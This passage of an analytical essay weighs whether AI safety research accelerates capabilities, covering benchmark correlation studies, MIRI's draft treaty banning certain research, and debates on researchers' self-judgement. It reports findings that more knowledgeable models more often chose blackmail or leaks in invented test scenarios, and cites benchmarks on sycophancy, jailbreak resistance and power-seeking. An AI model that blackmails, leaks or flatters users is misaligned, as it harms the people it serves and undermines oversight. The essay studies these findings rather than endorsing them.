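where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 100 percent and opposite orders give −100 percent. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

### Which benchmarks measured capability

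Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The table shows a selection, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, which researchers use in experiments on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language problems that fooled older models | 81.5% |
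| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also for work on oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people write to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
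| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models were better at recognising what is moral but did worse on the two tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability and that tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the numbers.

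The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers that are right when the model's confidence is $c$, the score is the average of

$$\big(p(c)-c\big)^2+p(c)\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

Only the first term measures calibration. If one model is right 60 percent of the time, another is right 90 percent of the time, and each always reports exactly that confidence, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the second term shrinks as accuracy rises. Across the language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure that keeps only the first term correlated at 20.1 percent. Researchers who want to show progress on calibration can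 therefore choose a measure that doesn't automatically improve as models become more accurate.

Ren and colleagues prefer such measures to agreements about proper use, because people ignore the agreements. For example, the paper introducing BBQ, a test of social bias, presented one part of the test as a check on ordinary question-answering. Scores on that part have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. Similarly, researchers studying how well models handle corrupted images once controlled for general ability but moved away from this in later work.

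### What a correlation can establish

A correlation across models describes a benchmark rather than the externality of a particular research project. TruthfulQA's 81.2 percent correlation means that a company can raise its score by building a more capable model. Someone could also raise the score by training a model not to repeat popular myths, with little effect on anything else it does. To find out whether a particular method has a side effect, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. The commenter under Soares's *Request* who thought researchers could measure externalities was therefore right about direct and immediate effects, but the *Safetywashing* figures don't measure them.

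The conclusion about scalable oversight is weaker than it appears, because the 77.7 percent correlation is based on how well models answer GPQA's questions on their own. Oversight researchers use those questions to test whether a person can get true answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues are right that a higher GPQA score is no evidence of better oversight, but the correlation doesn't show that methods such as debate are only capabilities research.

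The team was mainly interested in where safety researchers should spend their effort. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the study, argues that these researchers should leave to others anything that will improve anyway as models get larger. Safety researchers may have little computing power once AI systems automate research, and shouldn't waste it on goals that amount to making models smarter. That is a good reason to avoid some projects, but it differs from Soares's, since a project can be redundant without being dangerous.

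Readers of the post objected that the result depends on which models one includes. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two scores may rise together even if neither causes the other. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose. Suppose five models rank in exactly the same order for capability and safety, which gives 100 percent. If engineers give the weakest one enough safety training to put it first for safety, each of the others drops one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 20, and

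$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 20}{5\times 24}=0$$

The benchmark hasn't changed, but it would now pass as independent of capability.

One of the study's researchers replied that the correlations were a practical starting point and did not reveal a fixed property of a benchmark. He thought comparisons made most sense between models trained in similar ways. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also acknowledges that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale when models were weaker, and the team thought sycophancy might also become more closely tied to scale as models improved.

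### Measurements since 2024

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take risky actions in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, which again suggests that greater capability doesn't reliably make models behave more safely. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had listed among the alignment benchmarks. Researchers can't compare safety with capability consistently while they disagree about whether a well-known score measures capability or alignment.

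Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities can depend heavily on how it is scored. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the agent acted unsafely. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used only accuracy on safe records. Under a 40 percent limit, R-Judge fails by the first measure and passes by the second.

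The number of models mattered just as much. The correlation for harmless records was 0.85 on the first nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

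The *Safetywashing* study used only 26 models, so its mid-range correlations are uncertain. If the models are treated as independent random draws, a standard approximation shows that a measured correlation of 40 percent could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent. For TruthfulQA's 81.2 percent, the range is roughly 60 to 90 percent. The finding that some safety benchmarks mostly track capability is therefore fairly secure, but the 40 percent cut-off may separate benchmarks that hardly differ.

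Wang and colleagues also tested whether more capable models behave worse. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in invented scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to establish a real change. Among models with similar knowledge, safety varied by developer. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study can't show which ones.

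None of this work has produced a general figure for how much safety research speeds up capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how companies should divide their computing power. It needs a figure for this spillover to work out whether extra safety research also makes AI arrive sooner, and it assumes 0.2 in some scenarios and zero in the others.

### Thresholds as rules

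If a funder or a conference rejected any safety method that raised general ability by more than a set amount, someone would have to choose the models, tests and scoring before seeing the results. The team that hopes to publish shouldn't run the measurement alone. The scoring needs particular care. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, and Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower.

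A rule based on measured capability gains would catch direct gains. It would miss investment and publicity, which depend on how people react to a product, and uses that others find years later. A large measured gain is therefore a good reason to withhold a method or drop the project, but a small one is not enough to justify publishing or continuing. Researchers would still have to estimate the delayed effects case by case, with much less evidence.

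A threshold is more promising as a way to check what a company reports as safety research. Anthropic's figure for the share of its computing power that goes to safety depends on how it classifies its projects, which outsiders can't see. If the company published each large project's effect on agreed tests of safety and general ability, outsiders could at least question the classification. They could also see whether a fixed share of computing power reserved for safety was going to methods that mainly make the next model more capable.

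## Research bans in proposed international agreements

A treaty could bind everyone, including people who don't want a funder's money or don't agree with Soares's request, but its drafters have to spell out what it forbids. Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). They drafted fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, potentially for decades. They accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and offer the text as an example.

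### Why it matters that a rule binds everyone

People who decline capabilities work often hear that someone else will do it. Suppose that different researchers or companies would make the same advance at times $t_1\leq t_2\leq t_3$ and so on. If the first $k$ of them abstain, they delay it by

$$t_{k+1}-t_1$$

which may be only days when one person abstains and has close rivals. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. A rule that binds everyone also stops the replacements, so the delay lasts until somebody breaks the rule. And unlike individual withdrawal, it doesn't leave the work to the people who worry least.

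Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the AI companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argued in a 2026 essay that the incentives between countries may be less bleak. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, you should rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Count extinction as 0, a surviving world led by your country as 1, and a surviving world in which neither side rushed as $m$. Holding back is then better if

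$$0.9\,m>0.5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>0.56.$$

It can therefore be stable for both countries to race or for both to hold back, and to hold back, a country mainly needs assurance that the other will too. Carlsmith acknowledges that this fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will race regardless.

### What the draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

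- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- methods of training AI on scattered hardware outside monitored facilities, or of evading the limits on computing power
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

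A Research Controls division within a new international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Governments couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Researchers unsure how their project would be classified could ask the division for a ruling.

The division could also revise the definitions. In an emergency, the head of the international body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The vetoes would make the ban hard to weaken, but also hard to extend to a newly discovered method if one of the two countries is already profiting from it.

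The drafters named some categories of capabilities research and appointed a committee to judge the cases, rather than banning all such research. Officials therefore make the judgement instead of researchers.

### Numbers for computing power, words for research

The limits on training are much more definite. They count the arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
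| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above $10^{23}$ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses, but developers can tell in advance which row applies to them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, would have been over the limit. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Running at a realistic speed, these perform about $1.58\times10^{16}$ operations per second, so they reach the first threshold in

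$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.58\times10^{16}}\approx 6.3\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds}\approx 7.3\ \text{days}$$

and the prohibited level in two years. No similar calculation can establish whether a new method's savings are "dramatic". Even the numerical limits leave some room for judgement, because the international body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medicine.

The drafters would have avoided much controversy by limiting only computing power, but such a limit weakens as methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take only $10^{22}$ after

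$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3}\approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

and anyone could then train it without asking. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The precise limit on computing power therefore depends on the vaguer limit on research.

### Three projects under the text

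Hyena, which matched a transformer with 20 percent less training computation, is a good test case for the phrase *a more efficient training algorithm*. It is clearly a method for general-purpose AI, but few people would call that reduction dramatic. However, five such reductions in a row would leave $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, of the original computation, which is equivalent to a year of progress at the historical rate. The drafters' commentary goes further than their article and calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which would include Hyena. A real treaty would have to settle which version applies.

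An interpretability study of an existing model would probably be legal, because it improves no training method and people could keep running older models. But the draft doesn't explicitly exempt interpretability or alignment research. Whether a project is allowed depends on its effects rather than the researcher's purpose, so the draft has no equivalent of Soares's exemption for alignment researchers. An official reviewing the original work on induction heads would have had to foresee that other people would use it to design Hyena. The draft partly addresses such surprises by having each country set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries that fall under the ban. A researcher could therefore do a legal study whose result nobody may publish.

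*A new RLHF method* is the hardest case to classify. It trains general-purpose models, so the exemption for specific applications doesn't apply. It is also hard to tell whether the method would significantly raise capabilities, and Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle a similar question about the original method. The division might approve a variant that only makes models refuse dangerous requests and restrict one that makes them more helpful. It could ask for before-and-after measurements, but these wouldn't show how the method would be used later.

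The limits on computing power would add another obstacle. Above $10^{22}$ operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list, which wouldn't yet include new ones. Alignment researchers would have to test a new method on small runs first, even though the pause is supposed to give them time to make progress.

### Overbreadth and scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they defend it as necessary because AI improves through better methods as well as more computing power. They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be "somewhat broad within AI". For AI researchers, they concede much of the objection. The ban could also expand to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, because researchers could otherwise switch to one it doesn't cover.

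Governments have restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this kind of secrecy violates freedom of speech. The drafters acknowledge that such precedents show only that a restriction is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

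Scientists adopted a milder restriction at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A biologist can usually tell from the organism whether the agreement covers a planned experiment. Harmless and dangerous AI projects often use the same chips, code and text, so a list of banned inputs would be much less useful for AI research.

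Critics could object that a government able to track researchers and monitor their work could use those powers for repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also propose safeguards such as narrow authority and transparency. The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who doubt that it is coming would see no benefit to justify the surveillance.

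### Whether anyone could enforce it

The draft's main checks on research are interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and US and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) expands this list to 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers and AI systems that screen companies' code. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Some of the measures would work only after that is decided, since a program can't flag forbidden code until someone has defined it.

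Small experiments are especially hard to detect. About half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft lets people keep the equivalent of 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of eight. But he points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project would eventually want to test its ideas on a large cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most of them would obey the law.

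Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort falls to 10 percent and the yearly rate of improvement falls in proportion, the hundredfold saving that would otherwise take about four years would take 42. If extra researchers bring diminishing returns, so that the rate falls only with the square root of effort, it would take 13. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could delay progress considerably. But these figures are for research done by people. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and Scher considers hidden data centres the most serious challenge.

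China and the United States could also each block inspections in their own territory, because inspecting a suspected site requires a unanimous vote of the Executive Council. Each would have to rely largely on its own spies and on whistleblowers to monitor the other. As a last resort, the draft lets countries sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence. Carlsmith warns that enforcement by force raises the risk of a war between great powers, which could endanger humanity's future.

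### Proposals that leave research undefined

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies made a less specific proposal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask for a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

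Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness makes the letter easier to sign, because people who disagree about whether to ban RLHF research can still agree that governments should be able to slow AI down. But the letter gives researchers no guidance about their own projects, and whoever builds the tools will still have to decide what counts as automated AI development. An early test would be whether an agent that does alignment research counts.

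Carlsmith wants a system that can approve development as well as stop it. Developers could continue once they met the safety standards for each new level of capability, much as under companies' responsible scaling policies. Officials would then mostly judge AI systems instead of research ideas, but they would need reliable ways to tell whether a system is safe. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but chose limits on computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

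Carlsmith also doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, because many actors could build dangerous AI, governments change, and restrictions on algorithmic research are hard to verify. He thinks any delay should be used mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

Carlsmith's estimate of the harm from delay supports this. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today compared with future generations. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet this threshold easily, but several decades might not. A research ban that also blocked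 most new alignment methods could stop meeting it much sooner, even if every country complied.

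## Whether researchers can judge their own work

No treaty limits AI capabilities research, so researchers who worry about AI still decide for themselves which projects to take on and what to publish. Some think a careful researcher can judge each case individually. Others doubt it, because the researcher usually wants to take the job or publish the paper.

### Weighing each decision

Steven Byrnes defended case-by-case judgement in his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, and wanted people to keep questioning their choices after making them. He thought someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should later check what they are really working on, whether they have argued for the things they meant to, and whether colleagues are pressuring them into views they wouldn't endorse. In his view, an investor in AI companies should ask who would have supplied the money otherwise,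 and an interpretability researcher should decide separately whether to do the research and whether to publish it.

Regular checks would catch an estimate that has gone out of date, as the one for RLHF did. But a researcher whose views have slowly shifted under colleagues' influence is badly placed to notice the shift. And because Byrnes never finds out whether his own decisions were right, he can't learn much from them. He claims to have shown only that blanket policies would be worse, not that he judges well.

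People can also be too cautious. The post's author suspected that people fear making AI risk worse more than they welcome reducing it, and that they feel responsible for harm from acting but not for harm from holding back. Fear also makes them doubt uncertain benefits while they readily believe equally uncertain harms. Byrnes added that some people want to do no harm themselves, as doctors promise, whatever the overall balance, which is a motive rather than a mistake in reasoning. If people err in both directions, a stricter rule corrects only the errors towards too little caution.

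### Why the labels sort research badly

Applying a rule against capabilities research also requires recognising it. Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but poor descriptions of research. Good research often has effects nobody planned, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that cover all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. And most machine learning research fits neither category, since it improves performance on narrow tasks and does little for general ability.

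Ngo proposed looking at how people do the research. He asked whether they study a model's typical behaviour or its worst, and whether they want to make something work or to understand it. His examples fill a grid:

| Approach | Average behaviour | In between | Worst behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of what models do | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
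| Science of how models think | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means preventing harm from a system that may be misaligned, and agent foundations is the theory of goal-directed systems. Ngo suggested using "capabilities" only for work near the top left and "alignment" only for work near the bottom right.

Anyone can apply this grid without forecasting a project's effects, but it doesn't measure danger. MIRI kept research near the bottom right corner secret because it might advance capabilities, and Hyena's design drew on mechanistic interpretability. The grid could help a funder who wants deeper research, but it gives little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish a result.

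Two years later Ngo gave up trying to rescue the terms. He still considered the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he thought people now called so much harmful work "alignment research" that he could no longer defend promoting the field as a whole.

### Ngo's history and his argument

Ngo gave his reasons in *What just happened?*, which combines a history with a general argument about how people reason. The history is his own interpretation, based on papers, posts, two journalists' books and his memories of working at DeepMind and OpenAI. He argues that people who described their work as alignment research did much to advance capabilities, that many of them were rationalising, and that their colleagues hardly ever said so.

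The claim that many people rationalised is the hardest of these to establish because it concerns motives. Some of Ngo's evidence is about himself. He found that he had once strongly downvoted one of the few early posts on the lack of criticism of AI companies, probably because he feared that the field would alienate OpenAI. He also withdrew one example, his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper, after commenters gave him evidence against it.

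To justify a project by the difference it makes, a researcher has to compare what would happen with the project and what would happen without it. Nobody can observe what would happen without it, and many scenarios are plausible. A researcher who wants to do the project can therefore pick a scenario in which it helps, without noticing that wanting to do the project influenced the choice.

Researchers can also justify a project by the later research it is meant to make possible, sometimes through more than one step. Ngo distinguishes research on the hard parts of alignment, research meant to enable that work, and research meant to enable the second kind. He puts Christiano's early theory at the first level, Christiano's work on RLHF at the second, and Amodei's scaling of language models at the third. If each step succeeds 30 percent of the time, second-level work leads to research on the hard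 parts 30 percent of the time, and third-level work only 9 percent of the time. Any gain in capabilities comes immediately, whether or not the later steps succeed.

Ngo thinks the field could have corrected individual rationalisations if its members had been willing to accuse one another. Instead, they feared criticising powerful people and had a strong custom of assuming good faith. As far as Ngo can find, Christiano published no criticism of OpenAI while he worked there. As a result, people counted his thoughtfulness about alignment in the company's favour.

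### Rationalisation or disagreement

One reader of Ngo's post offered a simpler explanation, that people reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. Even without bias, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will accept more acceleration than Soares would. So will someone who cares less about whether humanity survives than about how good the future is if it does.

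Another reader pointed out that the people Ngo criticises had said other benefits could outweigh the harm from faster progress, not that there was no harm, so anyone who wants to prove them wrong has to estimate how large the harm was. Ngo replied that he couldn't do this, because he would have to rely on the same unobservable comparisons. He instead cited signs of skewed reasoning, such as the first version of Christiano's defence of RLHF, which by Ngo's account didn't mention ChatGPT.

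This position is consistent, but it doesn't let him say that the field's judgement gave the wrong answers, only that it was untrustworthy. The same difficulty affects any claim that a strict rule would have done better.

A third reader agreed that people rationalise but drew nearly the opposite lesson. The reader pointed to Calvinists, who read the Bible literally and systematically because they believed human nature was thoroughly corrupt. Similarly, the reader argued, AI researchers who distrust themselves should use standard methods that others can check, such as the economist's analysis of marginal effects, which is the kind of reasoning Ngo wants them to distrust.

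The reader has a point, as long as the researchers publish their numbers. Because Christiano and Habryka both gave figures for RLHF, anyone could see where they disagreed. Critics have much less to examine when a marginal argument has no figures.

### Choosing as if for many people

Ngo compares a researcher who justifies capabilities work by its marginal benefits to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. This is hard to do because other investors have the same plan, and each of them makes the bubble bigger in the meantime.

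His first remedy is to choose as if deciding for a much wider group. Others may copy the choice, it helps set the field's norms, and people with similar beliefs may independently reach the same decision. Suppose five teams could make the same advance, the first now and the others 1, 2, 3 and 24 months later, and the first four all fear AGI. If only the first team abstains, the advance is delayed by one month, but if all four abstain, it is delayed by two years. A team that expects the other three to go ahead will expect to delay the advance by at most one month, so it has little reason to hold back.

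The principle thus weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work, at least when that person has the same worries, but it doesn't settle what everyone with those worries should do. One commenter imagined that everyone worried about AI had left the field 15 years ago. In the commenter's view, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, more slowly, and anyone who warned senators about the danger would have looked like a complete outsider. Another reader noticed that this comment applied Ngo's own principle and reached the opposite conclusion. When several worried people leave a company, the total loss of influence can also be larger than adding up the effect of each person leaving alone would suggest, since the last to leave may matter far more than the first.

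His second remedy is for people to state the beliefs that a decision depends on, then acknowledge publicly when events disprove them or when they change their minds. He wants individuals to do this because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. An engineer who joined Anthropic on the understanding that it wouldn't push the frontier could have written that down, and would have owed colleagues an explanation for staying after the company did push it. This works for beliefs that events can disprove, such as a prediction that a rival will publish the same method within six months, but does little for a belief such as "the company is safer because I'm there".

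The third is a willingness to give up money, prestige or power. Ngo warns against taking charitable donations or veganism as evidence that someone can be trusted with power, because he thinks altruism and integrity are different traits. He gives more weight to criticising powerful people when few others do.

In the comments he suggested a firmer norm, under which the field would assume that anyone who appeals to a comparison that is very hard to check is rationalising, unless that person has shown a lot of integrity. One sign of integrity would be that colleagues could count on the person to expose an employer's misconduct. A commenter objected that enforcing this norm would require far too much conformity and would rule out many good strategies. The exception also requires people to judge the researcher instead of the project, and researchers who have never had an employer to stand up to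 would find it hard to qualify.

### The lack of credit for restraint

Jan Kulveit thought Ngo underestimated how hard this advice is to follow. Kulveit is a co-founder and principal investigator of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed why language models were bad at acting as agents. For example, the models had no equivalent of paper or a whiteboard to think on, and simple software around them would help. Such fixes looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and continued with its theoretical work.

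Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". A version of ACS that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members rich or famous, while the real one had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He saw the same problem in one of Ngo's examples of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about the company. People listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there, so someone with enough foresight never to join would have had a smaller audience.

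Another commenter added that outsiders usually can't tell whether a researcher turned down a job at an AI company or couldn't have got one. He thought the field paid far more attention to former company staff than to theorists such as Scott Garrabrant. Habryka disagreed, though both may be right about their own circles. He said that among the people around him, having worked on capabilities damages a person's reputation and Garrabrant is highly respected.

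The ACS example is weak evidence. The group's difficulties could have had other causes, and Kulveit said its funding had increased since the start of 2026 and it was growing reasonably fast. Its silence may also have gained little time, because AutoGPT and similar programs appeared within months. In that case, publishing would have done little harm, and the group deserves credit mainly for its intentions. But a funder who rewards only visible results would have treated ACS the same way if its silence had gained two years.

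One researcher replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would rather not die, and he thought Kulveit's account had lost sight of this. Kulveit said that perhaps tens of people he knew could keep this in mind year after year. He argued that most people's beliefs drift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence only gives them better justifications. He would therefore rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices.

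Ngo mostly accepted this as a description of people in general. He was writing for a smaller group who are close to being able to resist. He didn't mind if a field that gives credit for restraint stayed small, because he expected it to achieve more in the long run. He also acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifice while having money and prestige from OpenAI, and said this should make readers more sceptical of him. Another reader remarked that Ngo's contrarian posts had also won him a lot of status.

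A few people suggested ways to give researchers credit for ideas they keep secret. Researchers could post a cryptographic hash of an idea, a short code that reveals nothing but later proves they had it, and publish the idea once others had found it. Someone who had considered this said that proving one had a *good* version would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Another commenter preferred to assign blame for harmful work, like a tax on pollution, because anyone can claim credit for things they didn't do.

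### The unilateralist's curse

Even researchers with no bias can publish too much, because the one who most overestimates the benefit is likely to act for everyone. Conjecture raised this problem about speeding up AI, and Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had named it the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If each of $n$ people acts with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

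$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose several researchers have all found the same method, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. None of them knows this. Each independently estimates the net benefit of publishing, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The estimates are correct on average, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A single researcher then has a 16 percent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 58 percent with five researchers and 82 percent with ten. If all five also overrate their own work by half a unit, the chance for five rises to 84 percent.

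Five researchers who know about one another can act on the average of their estimates. The probability of publishing then falls to about 1 percent, because their errors mostly cancel. The errors cancel much less if the researchers have read the same arguments and made the same mistakes. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the probability is about 10 percent.

Researchers who can't consult each other can use a higher threshold for publishing. If each of the five publishes only when the estimated benefit is above 0.83 units, the chance that a harmful method is published returns to 16 percent. The probability that at least one of them publishes a method worth one unit of benefit is still over 98 percent. But if all five make the same error, the higher threshold keeps that good method secret 43 percent of the time.

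The unilateralist's curse applies well to publication, since one paper is enough to spread an idea, but less well to jobs, where an extra engineer only adds to what colleagues are doing. It also works in reverse when each party has a veto, as in the draft treaty, because the most mistaken party can block a good change.

But secrecy works only if everyone who knows an idea keeps it secret. The former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team who had objected to WebGPT also urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting. He now doubts that this made any difference and isn't sure he would do it again.

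### Defaults, reviewers and written reasons

Several approaches between a ban and unaided judgement can make individual decisions more reliable. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, proposed working some of them out in *Project Proposal*, written while the field was debating the release of GPT-2. He described some consensus, at least among safety researchers using mainstream methods, that they needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. The best argument for this was that someone else would probably do the same work within six months.

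Krueger mostly agreed, though he suspected that the consensus came from motivated reasoning and groupthink, because researchers wanted to continue their work and saw nobody else worrying. As far as he knew, no one had examined the question systematically. He suggested that one to four people spend some time on it, possibly up to two years, and write practical guidelines. These would help researchers decide when and how much to worry about a project's effect on capabilities, and whether to drop the project or just publish it differently.

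It is unclear whether anyone took up the project as Krueger described it, but others have since covered parts of it. Researchers who fill in Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet describe how their work might speed up capabilities, and Hobbhahn and Chan's advice on interpretability covers the choice of audience. Neither work specifies how large an effect on capabilities should stop a project, which was one of Krueger's main questions.

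*A default with a burden of proof* is the higher bar from the publication example. In that example, a moderate bar offsets the effect of having five independent decision-makers, and bias would call for a somewhat higher one. Conjecture set its bar high enough to stop nearly everything. The right bar depends on how many others have the same idea and how similarly they think, so a single standard for all research would be too strict for some projects and too lax for others.

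Outside reviewers help most when they don't share the researcher's errors. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, advises anyone considering a job at an AI company to discuss it with thoughtful people who don't work at one, because the company's staff may present the evidence selectively. But a reviewer has to learn the idea, and each additional person who knows a dangerous idea could leak it. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by consulting someone before they start, when they have a plan to discuss but no result.

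Marks also uses a test that needs no reviewer. He asks himself whether he would want every AI developer to know about his research. If so, he takes this as good evidence that he isn't doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. The test can detect that motive, but not research that would speed up all the companies equally, which is the harm Soares's request is about.

*Written reasons* take the least work of these measures, and they could supply some of the feedback that Byrnes lacks. Krueger recalled that whenever he gave up an ambitious capabilities project, he saw someone else do it soon afterwards. This may be true, but people remember such cases more easily than ideas that nobody took up. A private list would be more reliable than memory, and it would take far less work than the public hashes because the researcher wouldn't have to prove anything to others. A researcher could write down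 each idea with the date and a guess at how long others would need to find it. If others had published eight of ten ideas within six months, that would be some evidence that withholding such ideas gains little time. If they had published only two, the expectation that someone else will do it would be a weak reason to publish the next one.
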